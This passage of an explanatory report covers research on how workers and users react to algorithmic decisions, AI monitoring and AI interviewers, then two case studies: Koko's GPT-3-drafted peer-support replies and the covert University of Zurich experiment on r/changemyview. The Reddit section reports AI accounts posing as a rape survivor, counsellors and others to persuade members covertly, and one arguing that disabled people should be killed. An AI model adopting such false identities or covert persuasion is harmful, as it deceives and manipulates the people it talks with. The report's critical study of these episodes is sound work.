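| Choosing job applicants for a final interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker from recorded calls | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences for the first two decisions could easily be due to chance, but the last two are large. Lee had chosen the first two because they seem to need mechanical skills and the others because they seem to need human ones. She had expected people to find the algorithm *fairer* at the human tasks, because it would have no favourites. Some participants did mention its lack of bias, but more doubted that it could judge a tone of voice or notice a good applicant whose CV lacked the right keywords. Some also found it dehumanising for a machine to assess a person.

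People gave the manager the benefit of the doubt, often reasoning that choosing applicants was part of the job and that a manager would be qualified to do it. They rarely did the same for the algorithm, although a company had presumably chosen that too. But people thought that calling the barista in at short notice was unfair whoever did it. When the treatment itself is bad, it may matter less whether a person or a machine is responsible.

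About 30 people rated each version of each story, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, tested a similar idea with more people and examined the reason more closely. In their first study, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen which employees. On average, people rated the decision's fairness 4.92 out of 7 when managers made it and 4.21 when the algorithm did (*d* = 0.50). The gap was similar for promotions and layoffs, so people weren't only objecting to bad news.

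Participants thought the algorithm took more factors into account than the managers did (7.5 compared with 6.0), and that it gave as much weight as managers did to measurable things such as hours worked. But they expected it to give less weight to leadership, attitude and potential. Newman and colleagues call this reductionism. In their account, people first assume that software turns a worker into numbers, and then that the numbers leave out the context needed to make sense of them. An employee whose sales fell while she was training two new colleagues might expect a manager to know why they fell, but expect software to record only the fall.

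Even when people are told what the software considers, they can see its reviews as less fair than a manager's. In another study, 197 students read a detailed list of what went into a performance review, including a video in which employees could explain their year. The list was the same whether a manager or an algorithm did the review, but the students rated the manager's review as fairer (4.35 compared with 3.87). They were also more likely to feel that the algorithm would "just reduce me to a number".

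When an algorithm set bonuses, letting the human resources team adjust them by up to 10% did little to change how fair people thought the process was. They thought it fairer when the team decided and could choose to consult the algorithm. Bigman and Gray likewise found that people objected less to machines that only gave advice on moral decisions.

The gap was much smaller among people with more at stake. Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a large university about a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The employees knew that personnel policy would change, but not how. On average, they rated the fairness of a human team at 3.52 and an algorithm at 3.35 (*d* = 0.11). With a difference this size, a randomly chosen rating of the human team would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the algorithm about 53% of the time.

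The employees' ratings depended slightly more on what the process measured than on who ran it. They rated a process based on profitability, hours and completed projects at 3.30, and one based on leadership, attitude and potential at 3.58. They somewhat disliked every version, since all the ratings were below the middle of the scale. Replacing managers with software might therefore cause less resentment than the first study suggests, and keeping managers but making them assess people by numbers might cause more than an employer expects.

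These findings are compatible with the algorithmic outrage deficit, because the deficit concerns discrimination, while Lee's and Newman and colleagues' participants judged ordinary decisions in which nobody had clearly done wrong. Workers might therefore resent assessment by software in general and still be less outraged when software discriminates than when a manager does.

### Being watched by software

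Studies of monitoring have found conflicting results. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people resisted monitoring more when an algorithm did it. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found that people accepted monitoring by an algorithm more readily than monitoring by a human.

In one of Schlund and Zitek's experiments, 157 students met in groups over Zoom and invented themes for an amusement park. Some believed that a research assistant was watching, and others believed that an AI was. After three minutes, the watcher told every group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for their park.

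When the researchers later invited comments on the study, 30.9% of the students monitored by the AI criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of those monitored by the human assistant. The AI group had also thought of fewer attractions (6.1 compared with 8.4). But the assistant had spoken to the students in person, while the AI had sent a written message. A second experiment with 117 people removed this difference. Both monitors stayed in the meeting as a silent name on the screen and sent the same written message. The AI group still criticised the monitoring more (11.7% compared with none) and produced about 20% fewer ideas.

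Politeness may explain part of the difference in criticism, since students might not want to complain to researchers about their assistant. It doesn't easily explain why they had fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek see both effects as resistance by people who feel they have lost some freedom. Students who felt less free were more likely to criticise the monitoring, but feeling less free didn't account for their having fewer ideas, which could also have come from stress or distraction.

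The AI in these experiments was only a Zoom account that the researchers had set up. The students had a debrief afterwards, so they presumably found out then that no AI had been watching them, which is the reverse of learning late that one had. The published results don't include their reactions.

Raveendhran and Fast asked people to choose or rate monitoring before it began. In their first experiment, 117 students were going to take a test while an app tracked their performance and sent them advice. About 79% chose to have an algorithm analyse the data rather than a person. In another experiment, 215 business students considered two jobs whose employers tracked social interactions with an electronic badge. They were more willing to take a job if an algorithm analysed the data (3.54 out of 7) than if a person did (2.66), and they expected to worry less about what others thought of them.

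That explanation fits Raveendhran and Foulk's later finding that people felt less afraid of judgement after support from an AI. Even so, monitoring by an algorithm was much less popular than no monitoring. In a further experiment with 1,063 people, 82% liked their imagined situation at a company with no monitoring, compared with 47% when an algorithm monitored them and about 41% when a person did.

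One way to reconcile the results is Schlund and Zitek's suggestion that people mind an algorithm when it evaluates them but not when it helps them improve. They asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales, where either a person or an algorithm analysed some of their calls. When the aim was evaluation, people felt less free under the algorithm (2.49 compared with 2.85 out of 7). When the aim was feedback to help them develop, the difference disappeared. People were also less inclined to quit when the aim was feedback, whether a person or an algorithm analysed the calls.

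But purpose can't be the whole explanation. Raveendhran and Fast also varied purpose in an experiment with 1,101 employed Americans, who preferred tracking by algorithm even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions (2.91 compared with 2.59).

The two teams also meant different things by human monitoring. Schlund and Zitek mostly compared an algorithm with a person who watched instead. Raveendhran and Fast gave people the same badge or app in both cases, and the human version added a person who looked at what it had recorded. Few people would want a colleague to read a minute-by-minute record of whom they had talked to. This difference may explain more of the disagreement than purpose does, though nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

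People may also react differently when they experience a system than when they predict their reactions to it. Raveendhran and Fast's main results are about how people expected to react, while Schlund and Zitek's students had just been told by the supposed AI that they weren't doing enough. Van Zoonen and von Bonsdorff (2025) surveyed European online crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks over the internet, in three waves. Algorithmic surveillance was associated with lower trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, particularly when workers felt that it ignored context. These workers had real experience of such systems, but the survey didn't compare them with workers monitored by humans.

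### Job interviews with an AI voice

Job applicants can show how they feel about an AI interviewer by dropping out. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment that divided most of about 70,000 real applicants between interviews with a human recruiter and interviews with an AI that spoke to them. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Human recruiters then assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

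*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that 53,660 of 67,056 eligible applications went directly to one kind of interviewer or the other. The remaining 13,396 were in a group whose members could choose.

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to have started and still be there after 30 days. Since the last two figures are almost the same, the new employees interviewed by the AI must have stayed at about the same rate as the others (1.17 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.99). Any grudge the AI interview left against the employer didn't make them leave in the first month.

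Nearly four in five applicants who could choose between an AI and a human interviewer picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. They may have picked it because they could book an interview sooner. About 5% of applicants with an AI interviewer ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. Applicants found the AI's voice less natural, but they rated the interview and the recruiter about as highly as applicants with a human interviewer did.

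In a 2026 survey by Greenhouse, by contrast, 38% of respondents said they had left a hiring process over an AI interview. Greenhouse sells hiring software, so it has a commercial interest in how employers hire. Jabarian and Henkel also counted applicants who quit one interview, while Greenhouse asked people to recall whether they had ever left a process for this reason. If everybody had a 5% chance of quitting each AI interview, independently of the others, the share who had quit at least once would reach 38% after about nine interviews.

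Nine is a lot, and people who hate AI interviews would presumably quit early and repeatedly, so arithmetic alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Applicants for entry-level jobs may also be less free to quit than people with other offers. People who leave may remember the AI as the reason when the pay or the wait also put them off.

Applicants in the experiment may have found the AI more acceptable because it only asked the questions, while human recruiters judged the answers. Newman and colleagues' participants thought a similar arrangement was fairer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites earlier studies of highly automated interviews that found differences in how fair the interviews seemed and how much control applicants felt they had. Applicants might react worse to an AI that also rejected people than to one that only interviewed them.

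Both the applicants who chose the AI and those who quit rather than talk to it knew it was an AI before they decided. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people react when they try to impress a recruiter and learn only later that it was an AI.

### Messages from a manager who uses AI

Human managers may also send workers messages written with AI. Cardon and Coman (2025), in *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, surveyed 1,100 professionals about congratulatory messages written with different amounts of AI help. When a supervisor had used a little AI help, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40–52% when the supervisor had relied on it heavily. The share who considered the supervisor professional also fell, but by less.

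Respondents knew how much the AI had contributed when they gave their ratings, so this is another case of advance disclosure. As in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, they were judging a human's conduct. A supervisor who had a secretary write the congratulations might also seem insincere, but the survey didn't include that comparison.

The kind of message probably matters too. The debt collectors could learn from a good correction whether a manager or software had found the mistake, but congratulations are supposed to show that the boss noticed. Cardon and Coman also found that people judged their own use of AI more leniently than a supervisor's, so managers who write with AI may not expect their staff to mind.

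## The Koko peer-support episode

A message of emotional support, like a supervisor's congratulations, matters partly because someone made the effort to write it. In October 2022, Koko, a nonprofit that connects people who want emotional support with strangers who offer it, let its helpers send replies drafted by an AI. When its co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter three months later, many readers were furious. Morris's later statements differ from some accounts of the episode, which treat it as evidence that support stops working once people learn that a machine helped to write it.

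### How the test worked

Koko runs on messaging apps such as Discord and Telegram. A user tells a chatbot, Koko Bot, what is wrong, and the bot passes the message anonymously to another user, who writes a short reply. While people wait for an answer, the bot may invite them to help somebody else. According to downes.ca (2023), Koko promised on Discord that it "connects you with real people who truly get you".

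Koko Bot already suggested openings to helpers, such as "I've been there" (Graber-Stiehl, 2023). During the test, some helpers could ask it for a complete reply instead. They could edit the draft, send it unchanged or reject it. The bot introduced its drafts by saying it was just a robot, but the helpers didn't know the words came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model and a forerunner of ChatGPT.

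Morris said the test involved about 30,000 messages and 4,000 recipients. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* treats the 30,000 as AI-assisted messages that helpers sent, which would be seven or eight per recipient. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says Koko offered AI assistance on 30,000 posts and helpers accepted it about half the time, which would be about four per recipient. Koko withdrew the feature after a few days.

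In a thread of 6 January 2023, reproduced in Upcarta's *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, Morris reported that users rated AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages by humans alone (*p* < .001), and that response times halved, to well under a minute. Yet Koko had dropped the feature because "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Morris added that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty", because a machine has no lived experience and takes no time out of its day to think about you. He compared the difference to that between an e-card and a card that somebody went out to buy.

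Many readers took this to mean that Koko had let people in distress believe a human had written to them, and had told them the truth only later.

### What the recipients were told

Morris posted corrections the next day. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023) quotes him saying the feature was "opt-in" and that "Everyone knew about the feature when it was live for a few days."

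The experiment was opt-in for helpers, who decided whether to ask for a draft, but recipients had much less choice. According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), they saw a notification that read "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)". Morris told NBC News that anyone who objected could skip the message, though that was a poor option for someone who had just asked strangers for help.

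Morris also told Vice that Koko explained the idea to users when they joined (*Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling*, 2023). New Scientist first reported the test as though recipients had at some point been completely unaware, then amended its article after Morris's clarification (*Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot*, 2023).

If Morris is right, people saw the notice before they read the message, so this was advance disclosure, though a weak form of it. Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, calls the wording cryptic and points out that nobody outside Koko can check whether everyone knew. Because users knew Koko Bot as the tool that delivered their messages and offered stock phrases, someone could read "in collaboration with Koko Bot", believe it, and still assume that a person had written nearly every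 word. Others may have used the drafting option themselves as helpers and understood the notice.

### Who the "people" were

Accounts of what happened next conflict. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* and the report on downes.ca both say that users rated the messages highly until they learned that an AI had helped write them. The first adds that Koko then ended the test. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* says Koko's leaders found that users could often spot a bot's replies and disliked them once they knew.

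Morris told Gizmodo that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. He said users had responded very positively, but the company stopped because the exchange "felt kind of sterile". He gave Vice much the same explanation, saying that as you read more of the messages, you begin to recognise the ones the helper barely edited, and adding "at least to me".

This explanation is open to doubt because Morris gave it while people were accusing him of deceiving vulnerable users, and, if true, it would mean they weren't deceived. It also fits the tweet awkwardly. The team had built the feature, so they can't have *learned* that a machine was helping to write the messages; at most, they learned to notice it.

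Even so, the record supports Morris's version better. He never wrote in the thread that ratings fell. He wrote that they were high and, a few sentences later, that "it didn't work", and reporters who described a fall seem to have combined the two statements. Nobody has described a point at which Koko told recipients something new, or a second round of ratings after it. If every message carried the notice from the start, there was no obvious period before disclosure to compare with one after it. Scientific American's version is harder to dismiss because it appeared months later and may reflect a further conversation with Morris, but it includes no figures either.

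The reasons in the thread also predate the test. Four years earlier, Morris, Kouddous and colleagues argued in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (2018) that a machine's empathy might always seem inauthentic because the machine has no lived experience, and that the effort behind a supportive message may matter as much as its content. The thread repeats some of this almost word for word. Morris already held these views, so he would probably have written something similar whatever the recipients had thought.

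Some evidence supported those views. In the 2018 paper, Koko gave 1,284 new users replies that other users had written, but told about a third of them that the reply came from a robot. In that group, 51.6% rated the reply "good", compared with 60.6% of those who were told it came from a peer. The robot also introduced itself as "just a robot" that was "still learning", which may have lowered its ratings. But this result shows how people rate a reply labelled as a robot's, not how they react when they find out afterwards.

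The episode has since acquired a third version. According to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), the controversy led Koko to remove the feature. But Morris's first thread, which started the controversy, already said that the feature had gone. (The same article reports that the episode first drew the psychologist Anat Perry to the subject, and her laboratory has since run experiments on how people value empathy from humans and AI.)

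### The recipients and the public

The only known evidence of how the recipients reacted is Morris's statement that they rated the messages highly. There are no published interviews with them or counts of complaints. Some may have felt deceived when they read about the test in the news, and anyone who had missed or misread the notice would have learned only then that AI was involved.

The thread had more than 8 million views, and Morris drew heavy criticism from academics, journalists and people in technology. NDTV's *Mental Health App Koko Tested AI Chatbot On Users, Faces Backlash* quotes one commenter who wrote, "I can't believe you did this to people who needed mental health care." Gizmodo wrote that the unhappy users were on Twitter rather than Koko.

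People responded with moral outrage, and one former head of an ethics board advised finding a lawyer. They were mostly outraged on behalf of others, having lost nothing themselves, and were reacting to a thread that made the test sound more deceptive than it probably was. They directed their anger and blame at Morris and his company rather than at GPT-3, which fits the experiments in which people blame whoever deployed the AI.

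Koko may well have angered users before. Grohol recounts that in 2017 Morris's team released Koko Bot on two Reddit forums without warning, to offer help to people who seemed distressed. Forum users were angry that the bot was analysing their words without their consent. By Grohol's account, nobody had mistaken it for a person.

### The argument about consent

Consent was also the main complaint in 2023. Universities and others that receive US federal money must usually submit research on people to an institutional review board, an independent committee that weighs the risks and checks how participants consent. Koko had not done so. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told Insider that using the technology without informing users was "grossly unethical". John Torous, a psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that anyone going beyond standard care should "overly disclose" what they are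 doing, especially when people are vulnerable.

Morris made several replies:

- Everyone had to give consent to use Koko at all.
- The test was a product feature, and in a university it would have counted as "exempt" research.
- Koko collected no names, email addresses or other identifying details, and did not plan to publish the results.
- The test involved no deception and no added risk. Koko monitored the replies and sent users at higher risk to crisis lines.

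Morris probably didn't break the law. The federal rules generally don't apply to private organisations that take no federal money and aren't seeking approval from the drug regulator, and he said Koko had received no federal money. Gizmodo and the report on downes.ca both corrected earlier statements that such research was illegal.

His ethical case is weaker. Agreeing to a service's terms is different from agreeing to receive machine-written comfort when distressed. Researchers also don't normally decide that their own work is exempt, as the former board chair pointed out on Twitter. And anonymity does little to protect someone who gets a careless reply. Leslie Wolf, a law professor who writes about research ethics, worried that biased or unreviewed text could make people in mental pain feel worse.

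Morris conceded to Gizmodo that whether such work should go through a review board was an important question, and that he shouldn't have tried to discuss it on Twitter. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), he wrote that the company's clinical advisers would discuss review for future work. He later told NBC News that Koko was looking at ways to have a third party review changes to the product.

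Some of these objections would apply even without an AI. Luke Stark, who studies information and media, told Vice that deceiving research participants without good reason is unethical whether or not a language model is involved. Facebook caused a similar scandal in 2014, with no AI posing as a person, when it revealed that it had altered the news feeds of 689,000 people to see how their emotions changed. Other critics objected to the AI itself. The linguist Emily Bender told Vice that language models have no empathy and no understanding of the situation they are in, and asked who would be accountable if one made a harmful suggestion.

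The backlash therefore mixed at least three complaints, about the experiment, the apparent deception and the use of a machine. Nobody measured how much each contributed. If Koko had instead secretly paid professional writers to draft the helpers' replies, many of the objections about consent would have remained, but Bender's would mostly have disappeared.

Grohol thinks the test would probably never have come to light if Morris hadn't tweeted about it. Morris says he did so to be transparent. He was heavily criticized after the disclosure and could have avoided this by keeping quiet. People who use AI at work face the same incentive to keep quiet.

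### How much the ratings can show

Even the claim that people preferred the AI-assisted messages is hard to assess. Morris gave a *p*-value but no averages, and with this many messages a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Suppose that recipients rated 15,000 replies of each kind and called about 60% of them good. The standard error of the difference between the two percentages would be

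√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 15,000) ≈ 0.0057,

or 0.57 percentage points. A difference reaches *p* < .001 at about 3.3 standard errors, so a gap of 1.9 points would have been enough. The real gap may have been much larger, but the *p*-value doesn't tell you.

Helpers also chose when to ask for a draft. If they did so mainly for simple problems, which are easier to answer quickly and well, some of the apparent improvement in quality and speed would come from the choice of posts rather than from the AI.

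Human helpers could edit GPT-3's drafts before sending them, but Koko hasn't said how often they did. It is therefore unclear how much real attention recipients got from the helpers, who could have rewritten half a draft or pressed "send" after two seconds. Because a person was involved, the episode is closer to the case of the real nurse who lets a chatbot draft his letters than to that of Daniel, who didn't exist.

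If the ratings are roughly right, people who were shown a notice about the bot still liked what they read. This fits the modest label effects in controlled studies of support messages, because a better-written reply can outweigh a small penalty for being labeled as AI. Some recipients may also have overlooked the notice.

None of this measures the effect of finding out that GPT-3 was involved. To measure that, Koko would have needed to send replies without a notice, collect ratings, tell a random half of the recipients about GPT-3, and ask everyone to rate the replies again. It would also have needed to answer the ethicists' objections much better than it did.

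### What Koko has done since

Morris told NBC News in January 2023 that he had no official data to share, and in its own statement Koko said only that GPT-3's suggestions improved ratings. Koko appears to have published no data from the test since then, though it takes part in research. In Kantor's (2025) interview *We have to reach young people where they are*, Morris describes a trial with about 8,000 people in which one of Koko's short self-guided programmes did better than the alternatives on most measures.

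Koko's work now centres on such programmes. Morris told Kantor that Koko was also starting partnerships with companies that run language models and companion chatbots, to direct struggling users to help elsewhere. When Kantor asked what Koko had tried that didn't work, Morris mentioned depending too much on other companies' platforms and disappointing results in India, but not GPT-3.

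## The covert AI experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling its members. Koko's users, by contrast, had seen a notice about the bot. Many of the comments were written as if by people whose identities and life stories were made up. The forum's moderators told members about the experiment more than a month after it ended. Like Ruth, members had interacted with an AI without being told, though usually through a single comment rather than a month of letters.

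### The forum and the experiment

People post an opinion on r/changemyview and invite others to argue against it. Direct replies must challenge some part of the opinion. When a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum has about 3.8 million members, and its rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI text. The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked (Ho, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, 2025).

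The researchers wanted to know whether AI could persuade people who did not know they were being studied. According to their unsigned draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the AI saw only the post. In the "personalised" condition, it also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had made from the poster's Reddit history. In the "community aligned" condition, the AI imitated the forum's style.

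The researchers started with 34 accounts, but 21 of them were blocked within two weeks in a way that hid their posts from other users. Together, the other 13 posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments.

One account posted as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Others claimed to be a trauma counsellor, a surrogate mother, a doctor or a veteran.

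Such claims were common in the AI's comments, not limited to the examples journalists picked out. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined an archive of the comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 657 of 1,532 comments (43%), the AI claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity in the first person. All of these claims were false, since the AI had no such identity. The paper also found what it calls identity targeting in 46% of comments. Just over two thirds of the comments had at least one of the two features.

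The first figure is more informative than the second, because "targeting" didn't require the AI to single out the person it was answering. One of the published examples counts only because it mentions teenagers. A language model did all the coding, and Jaidka and Ahmed checked its coding of identity claims by hand in a sample of 100 cases. They didn't code human comments from the same threads, so it isn't known how often ordinary members claim an identity or lie about it. The archive doesn't record which condition produced each comment, so it can't show whether the people whom the researchers had profiled received more of the false life stories.

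### How persuasive the comments were

The draft paper gives the share of comments in each condition that earned a delta.

| Who wrote the comment | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Humans on the forum | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human members. But they had commented on 1,061 posts and analysed only 478, because they discarded every post that was later deleted. If posters who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, this would make the AI look better than it was. Assuming the three groups were about the same size, the 478 posts produced roughly

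(0.168 + 0.180 + 0.090) ÷ 3 × 478 ≈ 70 deltas.

Even if none of the 583 deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's rate across all 1,061 would be about 6.6%, more than double the human rate of 2.7%. The deletions therefore probably can't explain the whole gap. The Decoder's totals, which cover more comments, give a rate of 7.7% (137 deltas from 1,783 comments), also more than double the human rate.

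Other problems are harder to quantify. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the researchers for not controlling for bots and trolls, so some of the users the AI persuaded may themselves have been AIs. Some of the comments counted as human may also have been written with AI help. A delta records what a user typed that day, which may not be what they believed a week later.

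Profiling people, which drew some of the strongest complaints, seems to have barely improved the AI's results. The personalised AI beat the generic one by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers also reported that no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments. They had planned to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated, which would remove the most obvious clue. Even so, this contrasts with the Indian helpline, where some clients suspected that human counsellors were machines. Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

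### Forty days between two disclosures

After the experiment ended, the researchers messaged the moderators on 17 March 2025 to tell them about it and ask to debrief the forum. One moderator told The Atlantic, in *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), that the researchers were "rather surprised" by the negative response. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused both. The moderators also complained to the university, which declined to block publication. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April, 40 days after the researchers' first message.

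The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators late. That disclosure led to third-party exposure, which is how everyone else found out.

How members of r/changemyview learned of the experiment probably affected their reaction. Unlike people at a debrief, they read the researchers' reasons in an announcement by moderators who had spent weeks arguing with the researchers and who called the experiment unauthorised "psychological manipulation". Members might have been calmer if the researchers had promptly announced the experiment themselves and apologised. They might also have been just as angry, since the moderators had become angry without anyone prompting them.

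### The moderators and members

The moderators objected to the experiment because the comments broke the forum's rules on AI, nobody had consented, and the accounts had impersonated rape victims and counsellors. They also found the profiling invasive, and said the researchers had adopted it without going back to the ethics committee. They blamed the researchers first, but also the university, whose review they thought had "serious gaps".

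One moderator told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked beforehand. This team hadn't asked, and it had manipulated members, whereas other researchers had only observed them. The moderator also pointed out that Reddit forbids misleading impersonation, a rule that would apply equally to a human who falsely claimed to have survived sexual assault.

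Logan MacGregor, another moderator, told Ho that he felt violated. He had given up most other social media because it was hostile, and valued r/changemyview as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". The presence of AI was clearly part of what upset him. But he also called the researchers well-meaning and thought they were right about the dangers of AI.

The announcement drew around 1,500 comments. The Atlantic quotes members who called the experiment "violating", "shameful" and "infuriating". Tom Bartlett, who wrote that article, said in an NHPR interview, *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025), that members were outraged at having been unwitting research subjects and felt that AI content had tainted a forum they took seriously. The false identities added to their anger. Jaidka and Ahmed report that members also objected to the profiling,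 and that some asked how the researchers could know they had been talking to humans at all.

These reports consist of summaries and selected quotations, so they can't show how many members cared about each complaint. Members who didn't mind presumably wrote less. Many of those who complained had probably never received a reply from the AI, since the AI accounts posted in roughly 1,500 threads in a forum of millions. Unlike Koko's critics on Twitter, they belonged to the community that the researchers had deceived, and any of them might have read or answered a comment without knowing that an AI wrote it.

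A member of the research team wrote to Giovanni Spitale, another Zurich scholar, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, and asked him to keep their identity secret. It isn't clear whether any of the threats came from members of the forum.

### Reddit, the ethicists and the university

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that he said it violated academic and human rights norms, Reddit's user agreement and the forum's rules. He blamed the team and said Reddit was preparing formal legal demands to the team and the university. Most of his complaint would also have applied if the researchers had hired students to run the accounts. Reddit also had a reputation to protect, because it presents itself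 as a place where real people talk.

Research ethicists mostly complained about consent. The Atlantic's headline quoted the judgment of Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for over two decades. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent could be "low risk", and later co-wrote *The Ethics of Consent* about the case (Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer, 2025).

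The clearest account of what the researchers should have done comes from the bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Hurst accepts that researchers can sometimes study people without asking them, but only under four conditions:

- The study exposes people only to the kind of risk they meet in daily life.
- No other method could answer the question.
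- The knowledge is valuable enough to justify going without consent.
- The researchers tell people as soon as possible, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as someone studying a school would need the school's. An AI posing as a trauma therapist would probably have failed the first condition, though she admits that she might not have anticipated that if she had sat on the committee. All of these requirements would also apply to a study with human actors.

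Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, put more weight on the broken rules. He told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the researchers had wilfully violated rules that a community had built its trust on. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), argued that the researchers had also wronged the marginalised groups whom the AI impersonated. This objection to false identities applies whether or not any reader was fooled.

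Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University raised the objection most specific to AI. She asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A dishonest human can damage trust too, but can write only so many comments. After the Zurich experiment, members had reason to wonder whether any articulate stranger on the forum was an AI.

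The university's position changed as the anger grew. Its ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024, called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging", and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. When the moderators complained a year later, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing such important findings would be disproportionate. After the story became public, it promised an investigation and stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities.

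The university also put the responsibility on the researchers. It said that the committee's advice wasn't binding and that the lead researcher had left the university in September, before the study started. The researchers had cited the committee's approval in their defence, and the moderators blamed both them and the university.

As in the Koko episode, none of these groups directed much anger at the language models themselves.

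### The researchers' defence

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules and argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Their main argument was that people in an ordinary persuasion experiment know they are in a study, and are often paid to take part, while a propagandist's targets don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them. They concluded that "an unaware setting was necessary".

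They have a point. Studies like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, where nearly everyone recognised the chatbot, could underestimate what a hidden AI can do if people's defences depend on knowing that they are dealing with an AI.

The moderators replied that scholars had already studied these risks extensively without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes them as saying that they did not think "it has not been done before" was an excuse. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding agreed with what laboratory experiments had already shown. If so, the covert experiment mainly confirmed a result that researchers could get with consent, though confirming it outside the laboratory has some value.

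As a middle course, a reader of Retraction Watch suggested asking members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for research, without saying when or by whom. Members who agreed would have been more alert than usual, making the test less realistic. The same reader expected most members to refuse. That would have been inconvenient for the researchers, but they would have learned what members thought of the plan.

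The researchers said that they had reviewed every comment and that none advocated harmful positions, but according to The Decoder, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers' preregistered plan also allowed them to review comments "before or shortly after" posting, as Munger notes in *do not worry about ethical implications*. Munger's title comes from the instructions for the AI that profiled users, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

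In early May the researchers gave way, offering a "full and deeply felt apology" and promising not to publish. They said the community's reactions had made them regret any discomfort, but they maintained that they had acted in good faith and did not concede that the experiment was wrong.

### Anger at AI and anger at the experiment

The moderators didn't oppose all research on whether AI can change their members' opinions. OpenAI had used posts from r/changemyview to test how persuasive its models were, and the moderators cited this as a better approach. OpenAI worked from a downloaded copy of the forum's data, so its models' arguments never appeared on the forum.

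The members whose posts OpenAI used hadn't individually agreed to that study either. The moderators' approval therefore suggests that they could tolerate both AI-written arguments and research without individual consent, as long as nobody manipulated the members. But OpenAI also used no false identities, didn't intervene in anybody's conversation and broke no forum rules, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. Ordinary members may also have felt differently from the moderators.

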